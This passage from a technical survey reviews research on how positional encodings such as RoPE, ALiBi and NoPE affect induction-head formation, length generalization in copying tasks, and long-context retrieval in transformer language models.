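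From normal strength upward, scores rise with the strength of the position vectors, as we would expect if the position signal limits the previous-token head. At half strength, the average score is lower than with no vectors, even though 25 heads passed the test. Many heads probably showed the right attention pattern weakly but gave most of their attention to recent tokens, which can push the score below what uniform attention would give.

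Because the vectors are trainable, a model at half strength could in principle double them and match the normal model. Differences between the nonzero strengths after 4,000 iterations may therefore reflect how far training had progressed rather than what each model could eventually learn. This makes the study indirect evidence about speed, but the evidence is weak because it covers one small model at each strength, and even the best average is only about 1% of a perfect head's score.

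Mistry and colleagues tracked the scores over time at normal strength. On a larger set of 10 billion tokens of web text, the average score rose from 0.0003 at iteration 500 to 0.03 at iteration 1,000 and 0.05 by iteration 5,000. They reported only final scores for the other strengths, so we can't tell from their results whether a weaker position signal delays the rise.

It also found that the learned position vectors start out random and become more correlated with their neighbors during training. Sinusoidal vectors and RoPE provide that structure from the start, so they could plausibly make the circuit form sooner.

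Perplexity was the same at every strength, including zero, whereas the RoPE comparisons showed clear gaps. Haviv and colleagues also found that learned vectors did only slightly better than no encoding, while ALiBi did clearly better than both. The improvement in perplexity may come from encodings that supply distance directly, rather than from explicit encodings in general.

### A race on a synthetic task

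Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared learning speed more directly in *Deconstructing Positional Information*. They trained six-layer models with absolute vectors, T5's relative bias, ALiBi, RoPE, no encoding, and a baseline of random embeddings. Each input contained two trigger words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the model had to classify the distance between them. The results are averages over five random seeds.

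RoPE learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy, and absolute vectors came second. ALiBi did poorly, and the models with T5's bias and with no encoding (NoPE) failed. The random baseline learned the training examples but not the general rule. On a second task, counting trigger words regardless of position, NoPE and T5's bias did well, RoPE nearly matched them, and ALiBi did worst.

Six masked layers are more than enough to recover positions from a start token, so the NoPE model's failure supports the claim that NoPE can represent more than it readily learns. However, the task description doesn't mention a start token.

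The race is weaker evidence about previous-token heads. A head with T5's bias can attend to the previous token by making one learned number large. The T5 model still failed this task, because the task requires a model to find two particular words and then measure the distance between them. A previous-token head attends to the same offset whatever the words are, so an encoding can do badly on this task and still suit the first step of an induction circuit. ALiBi's result has the same limitation.

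Gu and colleagues then removed the heads of the trained models one at a time. In the RoPE model, removing one particular head in the first layer cut accuracy on the distance task by about 60%, while removing any other head had little effect. They call this a "single-head deposit pattern" and attribute it to RoPE multiplying position into the match between query and key, where other encodings add it. The pattern did not appear in the NoPE model, but that model failed the task, so removing a head could not have lowered its accuracy much.

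Gemma 7B's strongest previous-token head, by a wide margin, is also in the first layer. If RoPE tends to concentrate positional work in a single early head, the circuit could form quickly, since only one head has to learn the offset, but it would also depend heavily on that head. However, Gu and colleagues' head helps to measure variable distances, and they don't show that it attends to the previous token.

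### Studies that time induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when induction heads appear in models trained on ordinary text. They took the highest prefix-matching score among all heads at each checkpoint and fitted three straight segments to the curve: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The point where the rise begins is the emergence point. Across 35 models, a short formula predicted the number of updates before it:

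$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is the number of tokens per sequence. Model size made no detectable difference. Varying how many training passages contained repeated word pairs changed the slope of the rise but not its starting point.

The study does not treat the encoding as a variable. Of the 35 models, 29 follow the design of GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, and six belong to the Pythia family, which uses RoPE on part of each head. The same formula fits all of them, but this does not establish that the encoding hardly matters. All six Pythia models used batches of 1,024 sequences, larger than in any of the GPT-2-style runs, so the fitted exponents could include an effect of the encoding. The timing of emergence in Pythia is also measured coarsely. The formula puts it near update 390, and the closest saved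 checkpoints are at updates 256 and 512.

The formula does help interpret the loss curves of Gelberg and colleagues. For their batches of 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that induction heads start to form after about 600 of the 16,000 updates. It may not hold for NoPE models, which were not among the 35. But even if induction heads took five times as long to start forming in the NoPE model, it would have had about four fifths of its training left to catch up, and it never did. Its higher final perplexity therefore probably reflects something more lasting than a late start, such as a less precise previous-token head.

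Muşat and colleagues also keep the encoding fixed. In their simplified model, each item in a list has a random position vector, and the label that follows it has the same vector with its two halves swapped. Every sequence gets new random vectors, so the model can't memorize links between particular positions. It only has to learn the swap, and a single number controls how strongly it applies the swap. They found that the waiting time grows with the square of the context length in this model, where the same link works for every position. The wait might grow even faster with a separate link for each position, as in the ordinary transformer they examined first.

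### How much time could an encoding save?

An encoding can make the circuit form sooner only if the previous-token head is what delays it, and theories disagree about this. In the idealized training of Bietti and colleagues, the previous-token head forms last, so anything that makes offset 1 easier to find would speed up the circuit's formation. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the previous-token head is perfect before the long plateau begins, so a better encoding could not shorten the plateau.

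Olsson and colleagues found that the circuit formed sooner with smeared keys. This is still the best experimental evidence that finding the previous token accounts for some of the delay, but it comes only from small models with position vectors added to queries and keys. Cheng and colleagues proved that gradient descent can produce a rotary previous-token head and gave an upper limit on the number of steps, but there is no equivalent proof for the other encodings to compare it with.

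None of these studies measures when the phase change happens across all five options with everything else held fixed. The experiment would take fairly little compute. A 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small would be big enough, but a two-layer model would put NoPE at a disadvantage because its only known exact circuit takes three layers. The five versions would use learned vectors, sinusoidal vectors, RoPE, ALiBi and no encoding. They would train on the same data in the same order, with the same initial weights wherever possible and a BOS token at the start of every sequence. With batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts emergence after about 1,300 updates, or 170 million tokens. A run of a billion tokens would leave ample time for any version that forms the circuit later.

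Each version would need several random seeds and its own learning rate, because a rate that suits one encoding could make another look slow. Saving the model every 20 updates or so would place the start of the rise far more precisely than the Pythia checkpoints do. At each checkpoint, the test would record every head's previous-token score by position and its induction score by distance. That would show whether the previous-token head appears well before the induction head or only just before.

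A sixth version with smeared keys would show how soon the circuit forms when the model has to learn almost nothing to get the previous token. The extra time each of the other versions takes would then be an estimate of how long the model needs to learn to find offset 1 with that encoding. Repeating the experiments with sequences of 256 and 4,096 tokens would show whether this time grows with length, as it should when the model has to learn separate links.

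The circuit should form sooner with RoPE and sinusoidal vectors than with learned vectors, which have to acquire their structure first, and it should form last with NoPE. ALiBi is harder to rank. Its heads with the steepest slopes favor nearby tokens from the first update, so a rough version of the circuit could appear very early and then improve slowly. If the circuit formed only a few thousand updates later with NoPE, the delay would hardly matter for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

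## Copying at lengths never seen in training

A model can copy a string by running an induction circuit repeatedly. Suppose the input is BOS, a string of $L$ tokens and a separator, and the model writes the copy one token at a time. The token it has just written also appears in the original string, followed by the token it should write next. If no token repeats within the original string, an ordinary induction circuit can finish the copy once it has the first token.

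Each source token lies exactly $L$ places before its copy, while the previous token is always at offset 1. So under a relative encoding, only the induction head has to attend at a new offset when the string is longer.

### Why one matching token is not enough

Random strings contain repeats, so a single letter usually matches several positions. The table shows the average number of pairs of positions that share the same run of letters in a string drawn at random from a 26-letter alphabet.

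| Length of run | In 50 letters | In 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 740 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

Matching three letters at a time is nearly always enough to copy 50 letters, but copying 1,000 letters requires matching five at a time. Longer matches make the first step harder, because the model has to fetch the tokens two, three and more places back as well as the previous one. To match $n$ tokens, each key has to record the $n$ tokens before its position, and each query has to combine the current token with the $n-1$ before it.

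### From 50 letters to 1,000

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, trained 12-layer transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. A copy counted as correct only if every letter was right. All the models learned the task within the training range. On longer strings, ALiBi and NoPE did far better than RoPE, though their accuracy also declined. Hard-ALiBi stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

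Jelassi and colleagues suggest that RoPE does worse because its effect on attention changes more abruptly at new distances than ALiBi's penalty does, but they measured only accuracy in this comparison. A rotary previous-token head uses the same offset in a string of any length, so the matching step is more likely to fail. But the previous-token step could also become less reliable, because a longer text contains more of the distant offsets at which a rotary head's attention score nearly returns to its peak.

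A model with RoPE can fail to copy long strings even when it has seen the rotations involved during training. Each training context of 420 tokens held several independent examples, so the models encountered distances far beyond 50 but never had to copy across them. A string of 200 letters and its copy would fit in such a context, so if a model with RoPE fails on it, the reason is probably that the model learned to match only at short distances.

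### How Hard-ALiBi works

Hard-ALiBi replaces ALiBi's gradual penalty with a cutoff. Some heads can attend only to the last $m$ tokens, counting the current one, and $m$ differs from head to head. Within this window there is no penalty. The remaining heads have no positional encoding at all:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i-j < m \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

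A window of two tokens contains the current token and the previous one, and nothing in it favors the previous one. The construction of Jelassi and colleagues gets around this by subtraction. If a head's queries and keys are all zero, its output $h_m$ is the plain average of the tokens in its window. At B in the sequence A B, the head with a window of one gives B, and the head with a window of two gives the average of A and B. Twice the second minus the first is A. The same works for any token $t$ places back:

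$$x_{i-t} = (t+1)\,h_{t+1} - t\,h_t$$

The circuit can therefore recover the previous token exactly, although the head with a window of two has a previous-token score of only 0.5.

An attention window holds the same number of tokens at position 10 as at position 10,000, so attention in the previous-token step doesn't spread over more tokens as the text gets longer. The matching heads have no positional term, so they score a match equally at any distance. In standard ALiBi, by contrast, every head has a distance penalty, so even the head with the gentlest slope favors recent matches over distant ones.

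Jelassi and colleagues prove that two layers of this kind can copy strings of up to $D^n$ tokens, where $D$ is the number of different tokens and $n$ is the length of the match. The probability of an error is below the probability that some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice, which is less than $L^2D^{-n}$ for random strings of length $L$. The first few tokens of the copy don't yet have $n$ tokens before them to match, so the construction pairs each position after the separator with the same position after BOS.

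The best version in the experiments had six windowed heads out of 16 in each layer. Windows of one to six tokens are just enough to recover the five preceding tokens by subtraction, and the trained model appeared to match about five. When the team planted duplicate runs in the strings, accuracy hardly changed for runs of up to four tokens but fell for runs of five or more. The model's accuracy on ordinary random strings was also close to that of a perfect five-token matcher, which by the table above should copy about 96% of 1,000-letter strings. The agreement with the number of windows may be partly coincidence, because 12 layers can combine offsets in other ways.

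Hard-ALiBi's large gain over NoPE on long strings is the best clue to what limits a model without an encoding, and it suggests that the weak point is the previous-token step. Hard-ALiBi is in effect NoPE with a few windowed heads added in each layer. Both models have the same kind of heads for matching over long distances, but the windowed heads give Hard-ALiBi easy access to nearby tokens. A NoPE model has to work out which tokens are nearby from the causal mask, and we would expect this to get harder late in the text, where the signal fades. This conclusion is still an inference from accuracy, since the team reported no attention weights.

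In a second task, the models received a short run of tokens as a key and had to find it in a longer string and write what came next. When the key came after the string, transformers trained on up to 30 tokens lost little accuracy at 100. When the key came first, Hard-ALiBi still did well, but NoPE and ALiBi did worse than recurrent models, which compress the text into a memory of fixed size. Jelassi and colleagues suspect that NoPE and ALiBi make it harder to look up the key over a long distance, but did not test this.

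### Ten tasks at twice the training length

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared sinusoidal vectors, RoPE, ALiBi, T5's relative bias and NoPE on a wider range of problems. They trained models with about 107 million parameters, using three random seeds for each encoding, separately on ten tasks: copying and reversing lists of words, addition, polynomial evaluation, sorting, summation, parity, following a chain of variable assignments, and two datasets of commands, SCAN and PCFG. For the tasks they generated themselves, they trained on inputs of length up to 20 and tested on inputs of length up to 40. They could not include learned vectors, because a learned table has no entries for positions beyond the training length.

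Nearly all the models did well at lengths they had trained on. At longer lengths, NoPE had the best average rank, followed by T5's bias, then ALiBi, with RoPE and sinusoidal vectors ranked lowest. An average rank doesn't show how large the differences were, and only a few of the tasks resemble copying.

The study also measured how far back the heads attended in models that solved addition by writing out intermediate steps. With NoPE and T5's bias, attention went mostly to tokens close by or far away. With ALiBi it stayed close, and with RoPE and sinusoidal vectors it was spread more evenly. An induction circuit would produce the first pattern, because one head attends to the previous token and another to the distant match. But the team averaged over all heads and layers and scaled distances by sequence length, so the pattern doesn't show whether any head attended specifically to the previous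 token.

### New distances at familiar positions

A model may do poorly on longer inputs because they contain positions, or distances between tokens, that were absent from training. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separated these two causes by keeping every sequence at 256 tokens. One control token marked the ten tokens before it for copying, and a second marked where the model should write them. The two control tokens were 15 to 25 positions apart in training and up to 120 apart in testing.

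NoPE performed best at delays not seen in training, followed by ALiBi and then RoPE, even though every position had appeared in training. RoPE's poor results on longer texts therefore can't be entirely due to rotation angles not seen in training.

The RoPE model probably learned to attend by distance rather than by matching tokens. In training, the next token to copy was always roughly 25 to 35 places back. A rotary head can express such a range of offsets directly, but this rule stops working when the delay changes. An induction circuit that ignored distance should get most of the copy right at any delay, because the test supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step and, with 128 different tokens in a 256-token context, a match on two tokens is almost always unique.

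If this explanation is correct, the models either fail at the matching step or don't use one. Nevermann and Gros themselves suspect that the models have trouble resolving the distance to the earlier control token. They measured only accuracy and call for a study of the attention patterns.

The case for NoPE is weaker in small models, where it failed, sometimes even at delays used in training, while RoPE and ALiBi were more stable. The main results also show only the best of five runs for each encoding, although the runs differed little. Training on a wider range of delays improved copying at new delays, but each extra delay helped less than the one before.

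### Matching without a previous-token head

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the two steps separately, in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. They trained 12-layer RoPE models, with one head per layer, on two tasks with 17-token inputs. In the number task, a number specifies how many places to go back. In the letter task, every token is a pair of letters, and the second letter leads to an earlier pair that begins with the same letter, so GD leads to a pair that begins with D. Both tasks require one to four such hops.

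The letter task tests only matching, because the two letters are already in one token and no previous-token head has to combine them. The number task depends on position, but it requires more than a previous-token head does, because the offset changes with the number.

Urrutia and colleagues classify a head as positional if its attention stays on the same positions when the tokens move, and symbolic if its attention follows the tokens. Models trained on the letter task had only symbolic heads, while those trained on the number task had both kinds.

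The team then lengthened the inputs by adding irrelevant tokens to the beginning. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to a length of 850. On the number task, high accuracy hardly extended beyond the training length.

Because the added tokens came first, the distance from each query to its answer stayed the same. The test therefore shows how well heads pick out the right key among many more keys, not whether they can find a match at new distances. In the number task, the added tokens lie at offsets where the rotary peak may nearly repeat, so this failure probably has the same cause as the "ghosts" in Qwen3-8B.

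A theorem in the paper supports this reading. It concerns the gap between the highest and second-highest logit, in hand-built heads with one rotating pair and vectors of length 1. For an input of $n$ tokens, the positional head's gap satisfies

$$\Delta_{\text{position}}(n) \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per token. The second limit follows from a simple counting argument. If we divide a circle into $n$ equal arcs and place $n+1$ angles on it, two must fall in the same arc, so some offset comes within $2\pi/n$ of a full turn. For the symbolic head, with an alphabet of $K$ letters and slow rotation,

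$$\Delta_{\text{symbol}}(n) \le 1-\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{K} - n\theta\right)$$

With the rotation angles from the team's trained models, the positional limit falls from 0.07 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100, while the symbolic limit falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. Without rotation ($\theta = 0$), the symbolic limit stays at 0.29 at any length, which is the argument for leaving the matching head without positional encoding.

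These limits describe the constructions better than they describe the trained models. The symbolic limit reaches zero at about 291 tokens, yet the trained model still did well at 850, presumably because it had 64 pairs. More pairs also help a positional head by moving the near-repeats farther away. A previous-token head always needs the same offset, so poor results on the number task don't imply that it would fail at long lengths.

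Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning turned off. At 32 tokens, all three scored above 88% on letters and below 50% on numbers. At 100 tokens, they scored above 65% on letters and below 10% on numbers. The contrast is similar, but these models' positional encodings are not public, so the results are not evidence for or against RoPE.

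### When every local match is ambiguous

Matching a few tokens is enough to copy random letters, but not a string of zeros and ones. Five binary tokens can form only 32 different runs, so a string of 100 must repeat some of them. Even if both symbols are equally likely, repeats become rare in such a string only when runs are about 17 tokens long. If one symbol makes up 95% of the string, two separate runs of 20 tokens match about 14% of the time.

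In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy such strings in June 2026. Accuracy fell as the strings grew, often to well below 50%, although every string fit easily into the context window. The team also built 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a short block, then flipping some symbols at random. The models copied these strings less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

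Instead of matching, a model can keep track of position and copy the tenth token to the tenth place. This is awkward with an ordinary relative encoding because the offset to the source depends on the length of the string. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with RoPE, ALiBi or NoPE can copy every binary string of up to five tokens. Two-layer transformers with RoPE can copy much longer strings, so the obstacle for deeper models is not a limit on what they can represent.

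Training didn't lead to that solution. The team trained 12-layer models on binary strings of up to 100 tokens, with eight seeds for each encoding. When both symbols were equally common in training, the models copied balanced strings perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol, as we would expect if they relied on matching. Training on unbalanced strings fixed this for strings of up to 100 tokens. Models with RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and a hybrid of RoPE and NoPE layers all failed to copy longer strings.

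This study examined attention in a small two-layer RoPE model. The first layer had a diagonal pattern, meaning attention at a fixed offset, which a circuit needs to record preceding tokens. It also had horizontal stripes, where tokens attended to the markers around the string, probably so the model could compute each token's position. In the second layer, the head attended to the correct source but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens near it.

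On a string longer than any in training, the stripes in the attention maps broke up once the copy passed the trained range, but the diagonals remained. Attention at fixed offsets therefore seems to survive in this model, while the estimate of how far the copy has progressed fails. The matching step can't compensate because too many places in the string look alike. The evidence consists of attention maps for individual failed examples, with no scores averaged over many strings.

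Wen and colleagues propose giving each token two coordinates, its line number and its position within the line. Their 2D-RoPE rotates half of each query and key by line number and the other half by position. If the copy starts on a new line, each source token is one line up at a fixed offset in position, however long the string is. A one-layer model with this encoding copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times its training length.

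The advantage persisted in language models pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned to copy unbalanced binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of strings that models with 1.4 billion parameters copied exactly.

| Encoding | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE and 2D-RoPE in alternate layers | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
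| 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

Scores on common-sense questions were about the same for all three. But 2D-RoPE replaces the induction circuit for this task rather than repairing it. A name that comes up again two pages later is rarely in the same column, so the model still has to match it by content. The encoding also depends on line breaks. When an asterisk replaced the line break between the string and its copy, the advantage largely disappeared, although a variant that learns where rows begin still worked.

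### Borrowing length from another task

RoPE did better than NoPE in one study of length generalization. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer models on pairs or groups of related tasks, with shorter examples for one task than for the others. One pair combined copying strings of up to 16 characters with associative recall on strings of up to 32. In associative recall, part of the string appears again and the model has to supply the character that followed it the first time, which is what an induction circuit does.

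A RoPE model trained only on copying failed on strings longer than 16 characters. When it was also trained on recall, it could copy considerably longer strings. Adding string reversal instead did not help, so training on longer inputs was not enough by itself. Without RoPE, transfer between tasks was clearly weaker in most task groups.

This result is consistent with RoPE's failures elsewhere. The recall task had already trained the model to match at distances from 17 to 32, so copying at those lengths only required using the same heads. With RoPE, the model seems to reuse a skill well within the distances it has practiced but extend it poorly to others.

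Cai and colleagues disabled one head at a time and found some evidence that the two tasks shared heads. As training went on, copying worked at greater lengths when both tasks depended on the same heads. The similarity of the attention weights showed no such relation for the string tasks. The team did not identify any of these heads as previous-token or induction heads, so the study doesn't show which step transferred. Results also varied widely between the five random seeds.

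Nevermann and Gros report nearly the opposite. They trained models on two tasks, plain copying and copying only the even numbers, with different delays for each. Adding the second task mostly worsened RoPE models' results at new delays, but it improved NoPE and ALiBi models' results at moderately longer delays. The tasks and models differ between the two studies in several ways, and neither study explains the conflict.

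### Why the rankings differ

The format of the examples can also change how the encodings rank. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained models to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100. They labeled digits in the same place with the same letter, so that 42 + 39 became a4b2 + a3b9. A model can then find the right digits by matching labels instead of counting places, and an induction head can do this matching. In this format, models using FIRE, an encoding that learns a bias from the distance between two tokens relative to the query's position, were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while those using NoPE and RoPE declined visibly beyond 60.

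Without the labels, FIRE and NoPE did poorly even at 40 digits. In a smaller experiment with 10-digit training, models often added digits next to the ones they should have added, because they could not locate exact positions. The labels avoid this problem by letting the model find the right digits by matching labels instead.

| Study | What was new in the test | Encodings, best first | Runs behind the ranking |
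|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Longer strings of random letters | Hard-ALiBi; ALiBi and NoPE; RoPE | Average over test batches |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Longer inputs in ten tasks | NoPE; T5's bias; ALiBi; RoPE and sinusoidal | Three seeds |
| Nevermann and Gros | Other delays, same total length | NoPE; ALiBi; RoPE | Best of five |
| Wen and colleagues | Longer binary strings | 2D-RoPE; all standard encodings failed | Average of eight |
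| Cai and colleagues | Lengths practiced only in a related task | RoPE; NoPE | Five seeds |
| Zhou and colleagues | Longer numbers with labeled digits | FIRE; NoPE, RoPE and others | Best of ten |

Much of the disagreement comes from the second column. NoPE and ALiBi do better than RoPE when a model has to match at distances it has never used, but RoPE catches up when the model is trained to match at those distances on another task. The results also depend on the tokens. Short matches are enough to copy random letters, so an encoding that doesn't interfere with matching does well. NoPE and ALiBi lose their advantage on binary strings because short matches are useless there.

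Pretraining can remove the differences. When Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned models with about a billion parameters on their tasks, ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE performed identically. The models had been pretrained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so even the longest test inputs were short by comparison.

Exact-match tests like those of Jelassi and colleagues count a copy as wrong if any token is wrong, so they can exaggerate differences in copying ability. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time copies a whole string of 50 tokens correctly 95% of the time, but a string of 1,000 only 37% of the time. The score can therefore collapse when the circuit has become only slightly less reliable. Nevermann and Gros scored each token separately and gave the model the correct preceding text, so one error could not cause others.

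Random initial weights also affect how well a model handles unseen lengths. Zhou and colleagues trained ten FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. Ranking encodings by their best run shows what each makes possible, while ranking them by average accuracy also reflects how often training achieves it.

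Unlike accuracy alone, a patching experiment could show which step fails when a model can't copy long strings. Scherlis and his colleagues replaced a previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to offset 1, and the same could be done in the failing model. For random letters, the attention of the heads for the next few offsets would need replacing too. If the model then copied correctly, the patched heads were at fault, and if it still failed, the problem would be in the matching step.

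## Long contexts in pretrained language models

With RoPE, a longer text makes the second step of the induction circuit harder than the first. The previous token stays at offset 1, but a matching token may lie tens of thousands of tokens back. If the model was trained only on shorter sequences, its induction heads were never trained on queries and keys that RoPE rotates that far apart.

In texts longer than those used in training, only the slower pairs reach angles that are new to the model. SmolLM-360M, a small open model, has 32 pairs in each head and was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Over that length, its fastest pair makes about 326 full turns, while 11 pairs don't complete one. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token reaches about 2 radians in training, but a match 5,000 tokens back puts it at 5. Since previous-token heads rely mainly on fast pairs and content-matching heads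 on slow ones, the new angles mostly affect the matching step. Previous-token heads still have other distances at which their score nearly returns to its peak, and longer texts contain more of these distances.

### How far a single slow pair can match

Training on longer sequences would not remove the problem entirely. Barbero and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that in a long enough text, a head with only one rotating pair cannot give a target token nearly all of its attention at every position the token might occupy.

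The content of two tokens sets the angle between query and key before rotation, and the distance between them changes that angle. Suppose a pair of dimensions rotates by 0.0001 radians per token, and a matching key is perfectly aligned with the query before rotation. The cosine between them is 0.70 at a distance of 8,000 tokens, zero at about 15,700 and −0.42 at 20,000. An unrelated key about 20,000 tokens away that pointed the opposite way before rotation has a cosine of about +0.42, so it gets more attention than the match. The match therefore can't get more than half of the attention. The proof shows that in a long enough text, one or two swaps of tokens always produce such an error.

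Barbero and colleagues defend the one-pair assumption by noting that Gemma's heads often concentrate their matching on a single slow pair. The theorem doesn't cover heads that spread the match over several speeds, which might work over longer contexts. It also doesn't give the length at which a head fails. A slower pair fails at a longer length, and a pair that doesn't rotate at all avoids the problem. With the usual base of 10,000, the slowest pair would make about two full turns over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens. With the base of 500,000 that Llama 3 uses, it turns by only about a quarter of a radian, so an aligned match keeps 97% of its original score from that pair.

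Trained induction heads already seem to depend little on RoPE's rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes a number from each head's weights that is low when RoPE has little effect on what the head matches. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this number and the induction score on repeated random tokens ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. Each model's ten strongest induction heads were all among the 30% of heads with the lowest values. Many heads with low values were not induction heads, so a low value only marks a head as a candidate. It also doesn't measure how far back the head can match.

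### Slowing the rotations

Context-extension methods slow the rotations so that a longer text stays within the angles from training. If the text is $s$ times the training length, pair $r$ turns by $\gamma_r\theta_r$ per token instead of $\theta_r$. Three common methods choose $\gamma_r$ differently:

$$\gamma_r^{\text{PI}} = \frac{1}{s}, \qquad \gamma_r^{\text{NTK}} = s^{-2r/(d-2)}, \qquad \gamma_r^{\text{YaRN}} = \frac{1-\kappa_r}{s} + \kappa_r$$

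Position interpolation (PI) slows every pair equally. NTK scaling leaves the fastest pair alone and slows the others progressively more. YaRN uses a number $\kappa_r$ that is 0 for pairs that make at most one turn over the training length, 1 for those that make at least 32, and in between for the rest. For SmolLM-360M at twice its training length, the pairs keep the following shares of their speed:

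| Original speed (radians per token) | PI | NTK scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| 0.00013 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Position interpolation also disrupts the previous-token head, the first step of the induction circuit. In an ideal rotary previous-token head, the query starts one token's rotation behind the key, so the two align when the key is one token back. Interpolation by a factor of two halves the rotation per token, so the head instead attends most to the token two places back. Training on long texts can correct this, but without it the model would record the wrong token as the predecessor.

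NTK scaling and YaRN avoid that error, but they still slow the slowest pairs by the full factor. Gelberg and colleagues argue that this is inevitable, because a pair that made less than one turn in training would otherwise reach new angles. Halving the speed of a pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token changes its angle by 0.0005 radians at offset 1, but by 0.75 radians for a match 1,500 tokens back. An ideal induction head would benefit, because its matching keys start out aligned with the query and slower rotation keeps them closer to alignment. But the change can harm a head that has adapted its queries and keys to the original angles.

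The team illustrates the contrast with only one head of each kind in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With YaRN set for twice the original context length, the head that attends by position kept almost the same average attention pattern. In the head that attends by content, the last token of a long needle-in-a-haystack prompt shifted much of its attention from some tokens around the planted fact to others. The team did not test whether this second head was an induction head.

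A model can maintain steady perplexity on long inputs yet fail to retrieve information from far back in the text. In the team's own RoPE model, perplexity stayed steady up to twice the training length, both with YaRN and when the input was simply cut to the training length, but neither version could retrieve distant information.

### Removing RoPE after pretraining

Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, a method that uses RoPE for most of pretraining and then removes it from every layer. The model then trains a little longer without RoPE, on sequences of the original length. Longer inputs can't produce unfamiliar rotation angles afterward because the model no longer uses rotations. DroPE is meant to keep RoPE's faster learning without its limits on length.

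They first tried removing RoPE in the 494-million-parameter models they had used to compare RoPE and NoPE, training without it for the last 2 billion of 16 billion tokens. The final perplexity was only 0.01 higher than with RoPE throughout.

They then tested retrieval at 2,048 tokens, twice the training length. Each text contained four planted seven-digit numbers, labeled with keys such as "elite-butterfly". The model had to give the number for one key, the numbers for several keys, or all four numbers for a single key. The table shows success rates in percent over 500 trials.

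| Model | One key of four | Several keys | Four numbers, one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with PI | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK scaling | 19.4 | 21.1 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 0.5 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 36.2 | 9.2 | 21.4 |
| RoPE and NoPE layers (RNoPE-SWA) | 25.6 | 5.2 | 20.6 |
| RoPE removed | 41.6 | 28.0 | 23.3 |

Removing RoPE worked better than rescaling it on all three tasks. Its lead over NoPE is clear only on the second task. With 500 trials, the 5.4-point gap on the first task could be chance, and the gap on the third is even smaller.

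For the longer texts, the team also multiplied the attention logits of the model with RoPE removed by about 1.29, to keep attention from spreading over the additional tokens. They fitted this factor on text of the target length, so the method needs some long text but no training on it. The paper describes this adjustment only for models whose RoPE was removed, and the adjustment may explain part of their advantage over NoPE.

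The advantage was larger in SmolLM-360M, which had already trained on 600 billion tokens. After further training without RoPE, the model matched the original on standard short-context benchmarks, averaging 53.4 to the original's 53.1. The next table gives its accuracy, in percent, at finding a single planted number.

| Method | 2× training length | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK scaling | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
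| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| RoPE removed | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

The modified model had at least 30 billion tokens of extra training. Its short-context scores hardly changed, so the extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

The benefit is much smaller on ordinary long-document tasks. Across LongBench, a collection of such tasks, the modified SmolLM averaged 13.8, against 13.1 with YaRN. On one question-answering task, YaRN scored slightly higher for documents of up to 4,000 tokens (34.0 against 32.8) but much lower for those of 8,000 to 16,000 (20.1 against 30.1). This fits the idea that removing RoPE mainly helps with distant matches.

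Gelberg and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on another 20 billion tokens without RoPE. The resulting model averaged 26.1 on three LongBench tasks, compared with 21.9 for NTK scaling, 19.1 for YaRN and 20.0 for the unmodified model. They didn't report planted-fact tests for this model, but an independent test suggests it lost some retrieval ability. In *Massive Activations in DroPE*, David Africa (2026) hid a five-digit number in filler text. The original Llama2-7B found it in all 20 trials, and the version without RoPE found it in 12.

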